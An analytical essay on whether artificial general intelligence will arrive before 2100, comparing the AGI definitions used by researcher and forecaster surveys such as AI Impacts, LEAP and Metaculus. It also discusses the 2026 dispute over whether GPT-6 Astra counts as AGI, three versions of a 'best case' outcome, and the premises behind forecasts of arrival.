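# Whether artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100, and whether it would be good even if all went well

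## What counts as AGI, as arrival and as the best case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as skilled people do it. In one debate about AGI, AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters estimate how likely it is to exist before 2100, and when it might arrive. In another, people ask what would happen to work, income, political power and purpose if AGI arrived and did exactly what its operators wanted. Vague terms cause confusion in both debates. "AGI by 2030" can mean a demonstration inside one laboratory or the end of paid work, and "if all goes well" can mean anything from nobody dying to a just society.

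AGI has no agreed definition. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider AGI unmeasurable, and that others suspect companies like the term's vagueness because it makes progress easier to claim. That same month, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term in the early 2000s, proposed a cognitive framework for measuring AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models and checked by humans, lists eight definitions in use. They range from OpenAI's, which is based on "most economically valuable work", to "transformative AI", which changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

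### Three definitions behind the forecasts

In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, with no human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The instructions for both were to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore any part of a job at which a human has a built-in advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror.

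The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute repeats with experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a different target for LEAP. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

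Two hypothetical machines that are hard to classify show how definitions of AGI differ. One outperforms every lawyer but cannot fix a pipe. The other can do every job, but the law bars it from some, such as judging court cases and prescribing medicine.

| Definition | Outperforms lawyers, cannot do plumbing | Can do every job, but the law bars it from some |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Not enough: plumbing is a task too, so some machine must do it better and more cheaply | Counts, if it is also cheaper than people: a legal bar limits adoption, not feasibility |
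| FAOL | Not enough: plumber is an occupation | Counts, for the same reason and on the same condition |
| LEAP, 2026 | The plumbing is irrelevant, but the system must also beat strong professionals in every other desk occupation | Counts, if it meets the cost limit and people can buy it; a ban on selling it at all would block it |

Neither HLMI nor FAOL, the definitions in the first two rows, requires a single general machine. A set of specialised machines, one for each trade, would satisfy both, though few people would call any one of them generally intelligent. LEAP's wording describes one system.

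HLMI must also cost less than human workers, whereas a system could meet LEAP's definition even if it cost five times as much as a lawyer for the same work. Most clients would then stay with the lawyer. AGI in LEAP's sense could therefore exist for some time with little effect on employment. Strictly speaking, LEAP's panellists are forecasting whether more than half of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

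In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents put even odds of FAOL more than sixty years later than even odds of HLMI, although the two look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and do not claim to know the cause. They point out that respondents considered several particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, before they dated FAOL, and that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The date "when researchers expect AGI" therefore shifts by more than sixty years depending on which of the two is quoted. Sarma and colleagues note that in older surveys HLMI meant machines that do *most* professions about as well as a *typical* human, a much lower standard.

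### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some of the confusion over dates arises because people who agree on how clever the machine must be can still be predicting different stages of its arrival. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability begins when a system that can do the work first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

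It is unclear how long the gaps last. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that only shows fast deployment, and productivity gains may still come much later, as they did in the factories.

HLMI and FAOL are both defined by what machines can do. Sarma and colleagues wrongly write that FAOL also requires economic deployment; the survey told respondents that it does not. LEAP's definition is mostly about capability but partly about deployment, since the system must be on sale and under a price limit. A machine that the law bars from some jobs would be fully capable but only partly deployed, so we can't infer from a forecast of its existence how many judges it will replace.

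Forecasts of these events are usually given as medians, which can mean two things. One forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by year. For their headline year, Grace and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

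A conditional median is the year by which an event has even odds of happening, assuming it happens before a set date. LEAP's question has this form, and the resulting year can make a forecast seem earlier than it is. The median LEAP expert's answer is 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives the same answer and puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Her chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, some years later.

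LEAP's experts put a quarter of their conditional probability at 2039 or earlier, which by the same multiplication makes the chance of AGI by then roughly 20%. Asked separately about AI's effect on society by 2040, they gave on average about a 70% chance that it would be comparable to electricity's or greater. Mixing medians and averages like this is crude, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Apparently many of them expect systems that fall short of AGI to transform society.

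Financial markets provide decent evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, but not of whether a machine already matches a good professional. In Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin argues that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates, so investors who expected 10% growth would push rates to near 10%. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly, he thinks, because of spending on data centres, but they remain far below that level.

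### The dispute over whether AGI already exists

In 2026 several prominent people declared that AGI had arrived. Academics made this claim before the companies' autumn announcements. In February Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does "by reasonable standards", a phrase quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their method as accumulating evidence in tiers, much as people judge one another. The first tier is adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement because few humans reach it.

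Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that this confuses success on tasks with intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that a test under controlled conditions is poor evidence of that. Their best example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where evidence was thin, people withheld judgement while the models still gave confident ratings. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This supports their case less, because it is a forecast of AI's economic effects, and productivity could grow slowly even if a machine were very capable.

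OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He now told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) takes its title from his closing words.

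The most striking evidence on his side came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games in which players aren't told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median successful human. The humans came from a pool of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not picked for skill at puzzles.

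Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics object to the higher score because it depends on software that rival developers cannot use. That is a fair complaint if the score is used to rank companies. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the capability exists, since a person who plays these games also remembers what she was thinking a move ago. However, ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should manage the games with the standard harness too.

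ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. The test's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people learn to do.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the three who had answered the *Nature* commentary, replied that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang had, however, given a modest definition in March: an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He conceded in the same interview that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

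Marcus's standard is a list of ten tests that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that he thinks Astra might meet one or two of them. Roytburg gives three examples: writing a screenplay of Oscar calibre, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the ten describe superintelligence and that critics keep changing the criteria. This seems right about the screenplay, since hardly any educated adult could write one, but most people can laugh at the right moments. The ARC-AGI-3 result is real evidence that machines are getting closer to passing the video game test, although ARC Prize's games are far simpler than commercial ones.

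The two sides mostly agree about what Astra did, and much of their disagreement is over what counts as AGI. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, AGI existed before Astra. By HLMI or FAOL it does not exist, because machines cannot yet do every physical job, let alone do it more cheaply. LEAP's definition is harder to apply because someone would have to compare Astra with strong professionals in each occupation, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test occupational work. Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one anecdote about a superseded model, but it bears on whether a system can finish a job unsupervised, which game scores do not measure.

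### Three versions of the best case

The debate about whether AGI would be good assumes that AGI exists and that people use it widely. It usually also assumes that AGI is intent-aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its operators want. Intent alignment does not ensure that those operators want anything good, so a swindler's intent-aligned system would help with the swindle. Nor does it ensure that people who don't operate any AI would fare well.

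People who speak of the "best case" therefore may have quite different worlds in mind. The sorting below is this text's own.

The minimal best case assumes only that AGI is intent-aligned and causes no takeover or mass death. An outcome can therefore count as a success even if people lose their livelihoods. For example, a firm might run its books, contracts and planning on AGI systems that work perfectly and delight its owners, while its former accountant has no job, no income and no prospect of finding work.

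In the shared best case, everyone also has a good material standard of living. The same accountant now receives a monthly payment that covers a comfortable flat, her medical care and a holiday. A council of officials and company heads sets the amount. She cannot vote them out or take them to court, and a strike would be pointless because nobody needs her work.

In the full best case, those who hold power also remain accountable to everyone else. Her payment is the same as before, and how she fills her days is still an open question, but she and her neighbours can remove the government that sets the payment. When a court orders a company to switch off one of its systems, the company obeys.

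Because these versions differ, an objection to one may not apply to the others. The objection that a successful AGI would be bad because people would go hungry applies only to the minimal version. The later sections test each argument against all three.

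## What experts and forecasters say about AGI before 2100

Most groups that forecast AGI think it will probably arrive this century. In the spring of 2026, the experts and the superforecasters on the LEAP panel both gave this a median chance of 80%. Earlier groups of forecasters gave between 60% and 81%, though for somewhat different events. Opinions about the year vary much more. Estimates of when AGI will have a 50% chance of having arrived range from the early 2030s to the 2090s, and a good part of that range comes from the wording of the questions.

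### From LEAP's 80% to a date

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed at least 264 experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in LEAP's eighth wave. They estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it happens before 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

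Those years assume arrival before 2100, so the experts' overall chances are lower:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

Another 20% lies between 2065 and 2100, and the last 20% is the chance that the panel does not agree by then. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, that happens around 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the date by which experts give AGI even odds.

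This is only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose the panel had three members. The first gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The second answers 80% and 30%, and the third 96% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 54%, 24% and 48%, so the true median is 48%. The error disappears if the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. That is probably true of many forecasters, so 40% may not be far off, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

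The span from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts by 339 experts from the panel's first waves. They found that roughly half the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%. A summary such as "80%, 2050" would hide any similar disagreement about AGI.

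### Four rounds of asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, has now asked AI researchers about HLMI and FAOL four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, the year of even odds for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 round.)

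The predicted wait for AGI, measured from the date of each survey, fell from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 come from researchers predicting an earlier date. Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding, based on a small dataset, that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The last two surveys, at 24 and 18 years, fall in that range. But if researchers always predicted the same wait, the predicted date would get later with each survey, and it has got earlier every time.

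Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when the date moved by 12 or 13 years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023 from two publication venues to six, which alone could have shifted the date, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar views to those from the original two. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates could not move much earlier. Still, ChatGPT seems to have changed their general outlook more than their view of any particular task.

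Forecasts for FAOL have fluctuated more. The year by which the combined forecast gives it a 50% chance was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round. The latest forecast is therefore the first to make full automation by 2100 slightly more likely than not, though a two-year margin means little. The combined figure may also describe few actual researchers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the individual answers from the 2023 round to estimate the probability each respondent would give to FAOL by 2100. He found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, which can average out to about 50%.

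### Superforecasters and online communities

The superforecasters gave their earlier answers in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts forecast and debated threats to humanity, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Superforecasters at Good Judgment, a forecasting company, answered a question that defined AGI differently and put the chance at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

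In the same year, Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, estimated an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came first, and a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. That condition raises the 81% a little compared with LEAP's 80%, which includes the possibility that a war or pandemic ends AI research.

Samotsvety also combined its members' answers in an unusual way, dropping the highest and lowest, converting the rest to odds and taking their geometric mean. Adamczewski shows how much this choice can matter. If two people put an event at 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to the equivalent of 1.0%, because it gives more weight to the tenfold drop in that person's estimate. Whether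 this is an improvement depends on whether that person had good reason to be so confident. Dropping the extremes, as Samotsvety did, protects against unjustified confidence of this kind.

The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a public website where anyone can enter forecasts. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Both forecasts come from the same site and from crowds of similar size, so the four-year gap suggests that the date depends a good deal on what "general" means.

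A small poll points the same way as Metaculus. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, so two-thirds think it is here or will be by 2031. Only 3.9% said that nobody can build it. But 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who expect AGI within five years must expect the breakthrough by then too. The poll is weak evidence about the whole field, but it does show that many active researchers will say AGI is here or coming soon if the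 definition doesn't mention cost or require AGI to handle every occupation.

The table shows these results alongside those of a 2012–2013 survey by Müller and Bostrom (2025), reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. That survey used the older, lower standard for HLMI, which covers only most professions.

| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Chance by 2100 | Even odds |
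|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | HLMI, lower standard | At least 90% (90% by 2075) | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | FAOL under 50% | 2061; 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | FAOL under 50% | 2059; 2164 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AGI | 74.8% | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| Good Judgment, 2022 | Superforecasters | AGI, different definition | 60% | Between 2070 and 2100 |
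| Samotsvety, 2022 | A forecasting group | Transformative AI, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | Not given |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | HLMI just under 80%; FAOL just under 50% | 2047; 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 (Portfolio) | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | FAOL just over 50% | 2042; 2098 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% | About 2057 (2050 if it happens before 2100) |
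| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 80% | Later than 2047 (2047 if it happens before 2100) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 website users | First general AI system | Not given | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 (Playtech) | 103 authors of AI papers | AGI, no cost limit | Not given | Two-thirds say within five years or already |

### Has the chance by 2100 changed as much as the date?

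*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert forecast, reports that "every group shortened their estimates in recent years". The estimated chance of AGI by 2100 seems to have changed much less.

Superforecasters offer the best comparison over time, although the groups and questions differed. Those in the 2022 tournament gave a 74.8% chance of AGI by 2100, and those on the 2026 LEAP panel gave 80%. Their chance by 2050 roughly doubled, from 21% to a little over 40% (0.8 × 0.5 gives 40% by 2047). Comparing odds is fairer, because high probabilities have less room to rise. The odds of AGI by 2050 rose to about two and a half times their 2022 level, while the odds by 2100 rose by about a third.

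Even that third may not be a real change of opinion. In 2022 the two groups of superforecasters already differed by 15 points about 2100, three times the rise since then, presumably in part because they used different definitions. They differed much less about 2050, for which a straight line between Good Judgment's figures for 2043 and 2070 gives about 19%, compared with the tournament's 21%. Differences in wording could therefore easily explain the whole rise for 2100, but the doubling for 2050 since 2022 is hard to explain by wording alone.

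This pattern is to be expected. If LEAP's experts moved all their dates ten years earlier, their chance of AGI by 2050 would rise 13 points to about 53%, their current figure for 2060. Their chance by 2100 would rise perhaps 5 points, because they put little probability on AGI first arriving so late. Good news about AI progress mostly leads people who already expect AGI to expect it sooner. It does less to persuade those who think that the whole approach is mistaken, or that some tasks will always need people.

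The FAOL forecast behaves differently because researchers give it even odds only near 2100. Any general shift in opinion therefore directly changes the estimated chance by that year, which rose past 50% in the latest round.

The recent shift looks even smaller when compared with the older survey. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A decade later, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when HLMI would reach the same two probabilities. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show medians of 20 and 50 years, or about 2043 and 2073. The later survey defined HLMI more strictly, so in a sense researchers had become more optimistic about machines. But a 2013 forecast of "probably in the 2040s, almost certainly by 2100" would not have needed revising ten years later.

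A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2022 superforecaster figures now deserve little weight. The figures predate ChatGPT and the newer reasoning models, and the forecasters had shown their skill on near-term political events, which may not carry over to a new technology decades away. The first point has held up well. In 2026, superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. Their median year for the first model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. But the second point applies equally to the superforecasters' newer forecasts, including 2047 for AGI.

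### How wording moves the answer

The largest puzzle in the AI Impacts surveys is the gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), which ought to arrive almost together. The gap was 75 years in 2016, about 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. Although it has shrunk since 2022, it is still somewhat larger than any change in either date from one survey to the next. The biggest such change was in 2023, when the FAOL date was 48 years closer than in the 2022 survey.

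The order of the questions is one likely contributor. Just before dating FAOL, respondents had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably answer more cautiously than somebody who sees only the words "every task", which would make FAOL the more considered answer. But the exercise could also mislead respondents by fixing their attention on one unusual job, such as priest or ballet dancer, in which people value having a human. The instructions told respondents to ignore such advantages, but it is hard to know how many managed to. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still has no clear explanation after the fourth round.

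Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it, then extending that rate into the future. The median projection for 2023 was 19 years, against 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, which slightly favours the earlier HLMI date. However, the estimate covers only respondents' own research areas, such as vision or language, and an area can reach human level long before a machine can rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges.

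The format of the question also has a large effect. For every milestone, AI Impacts gave half of its respondents three probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half three years and asked for the matching probabilities. The two formats are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the respondents who named years gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave it even odds within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057. Neither format is obviously the right one, and LEAP's question, which uses both, could be vulnerable to the same effect.

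Adamczewski proposes combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, since journalists and others have quoted the HLMI date far more often. For the median respondent, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would also report the range for the middle half of respondents, which runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Including the ranges is a clear improvement. The combined date is more doubtful, and he says he is only moderately confident in merging the two answers. It stops people from choosing whichever date suits them, but 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers and might not be anyone's view. It seems better to quote both dates and say that nobody knows which one researchers would stand by if they saw them together.

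### Who answers, and who does not

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and researchers who find AGI absurd may be less likely to reply. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

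In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers had replied more often than others, and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This shows that respondents resembled non-respondents in the characteristics AI Impacts could look up, but they could still differ in their opinion of AGI. In each of the first three rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so the headline date depends somewhat on the mix of countries among respondents.

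Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which it drew the sample. Leaving these researchers out very likely makes the forecast dates later. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. It is less clear that including more company staff would make the dates more accurate. They see unreleased systems before anyone else, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress.

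The December 2024 answers are also old. AI Impacts published them 21 months later, after companies had released several more generations of models. Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved by more than a decade after the previous burst of progress, in 2022 and 2023. If they reacted at all similarly to the models of 2025 and 2026, the 2042 forecast is already out of date.

LEAP's own surveys suggest a smaller reaction. The institute asked the same panellists in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale in which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. This is a different question from when AGI will arrive, though, and people may hesitate to contradict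 what they told the same institute nine months earlier.

Some forecasts come from groups that people join because they take AGI seriously, rather than from broad surveys. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, 59 participants let the organisers publish their forecasts. The dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving were much closer together than those of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. That could be because the summit's question set the threshold at 90% where AI Impacts wrote "every", so disagreement about the last, hardest tasks did not affect the answers. The more likely reason is that people who read the same essays and attend the same meetings tend to arrive at similar dates.

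### Forecasting what a panel will say

A problem with LEAP's question is that it asks when the panel will agree that AGI exists. A panellist who is sure that AGI will exist in 2040, but expects most of her colleagues not to accept this until 2050, should answer 2050. The institute had a good reason to choose this form, because a forecast needs an agreed way to tell whether it came true, and no instrument measures AGI. But the answers are forecasts of expert opinion, which could recognise AGI years after it arrives or, if a product launch is impressive enough, before it does.

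The arguments of 2026 over GPT-6 Astra suggest that opinion will lag. Because LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation, somebody will always be able to name one that no one has tested. Many of today's panellists will be dead well before 2100, and those who vote in their place may have other standards. The institute's post also doesn't make clear whether "panellists" includes members of the public. LEAP has had about 1,400 of them, several times the number of experts. They expect slower progress than the experts do, so a majority that includes them could take longer to form.

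The institute's post gives two different standards. The main text sets the 90th-percentile standard and the price limit, while a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and includes no price limit. A translator or an accountant can be better than nine in ten colleagues and still be far from the best in the world. If some panellists had the footnote's standard in mind, they were forecasting a harder event, and the dates for the main text's standard should be earlier.

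The institute at first misreported the answers to an earlier LEAP question. The question, put to the panel in 2025, presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will pick "rapid" would give that answer, and so would one who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody picks it and otherwise expects nobody to. Of the two, only the second believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a reader pointed out the error on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel.

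The same reader also complained that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left people who expected much less with nothing to choose. This seems less damaging, because a sceptic could still pick "slow" as the nearest match, although offering near-AGI as the most cautious option may well make fast progress seem normal. The 2026 question avoids both problems because panellists give a probability, and those who doubt that AGI will come at all can enter a low one.

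## The argument for arrival this century and the record of past forecasts

The case for AGI before 2100 does not depend on any one company or technique. It has four premises:

1. A machine that does what AGI requires is physically possible.
2. People keep putting effort and money into building one.
3. Some method, either in use today or not yet invented, is good enough, and somebody makes it work within about 74 years.
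4. No catastrophe, ban or lasting pause stops them first.

If all four premises are true, AGI will arrive this century. Someone who is 95% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should put the chance at about 81%, close to the LEAP panel's 80%. At 90% for each, the chance is only 66%, so agreeing with the panel requires being quite confident of every premise. Multiplying like this can also make an event look too unlikely, because the doubts overlap. If funding runs out, it will probably be because the methods have produced less than expected, so counting both doubts in full counts the same failure twice.

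### Physical possibility

Human brains already do all the mental work in question, on about 20 watts of power, and brains are physical objects. Unless brains rely on something that no machine could copy, a machine could do the same work. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks they do, because he believes human understanding involves processes that no computer can carry out. But the surveys define AGI by what a machine gets done, so a machine that outperformed good lawyers without understanding anything would still count.

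Cost is a better reason for doubt. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power in living tissue, but it does not show that a machine will ever do an accountant's work for less than an accountant charges, as HLMI requires. Still, no known law of physics makes intelligence expensive, and the price of computing has fallen for decades. The Cybernews poll suggests that very few researchers reject this premise outright.

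### Money, power and chips

Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects noticeable slowing from 2027. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will plateau before 2030, for example because data or energy run short, but also that it will continue or accelerate dramatically.

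Electricity is one limit on AI's growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts the capacity of the world's largest data centres at 36 gigawatts in 2024. LEAP's median expert expects 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, growth of about 17% a year. AI can take a larger share of that capacity, and newer chips do more work per watt, but that share can't exceed 100%. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, so a war there could set the industry back by years.

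Slower growth in computing power would matter a good deal. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 to enormous data centres and algorithms that use them better. AI systems might make up for some of the slowdown by speeding up research, but the evidence that they already do so is mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that an internal index of capability at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits his company's acceleration in 2026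 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

All of this concerns the speed of progress, but the premise requires only that the work continues. If AGI is ten years away at the present pace, and progress then slows to a quarter of that pace, AGI would arrive in 2066. A collapse in funding would do more damage, but AI funding also collapsed in the 1970s and around 1990, and the field recovered both times. Several such collapses could occur and still leave time for AGI to arrive before 2100.

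### Doubts about current methods

The third premise is the most disputed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text has no working model of the physical world and so cannot plan well in it. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

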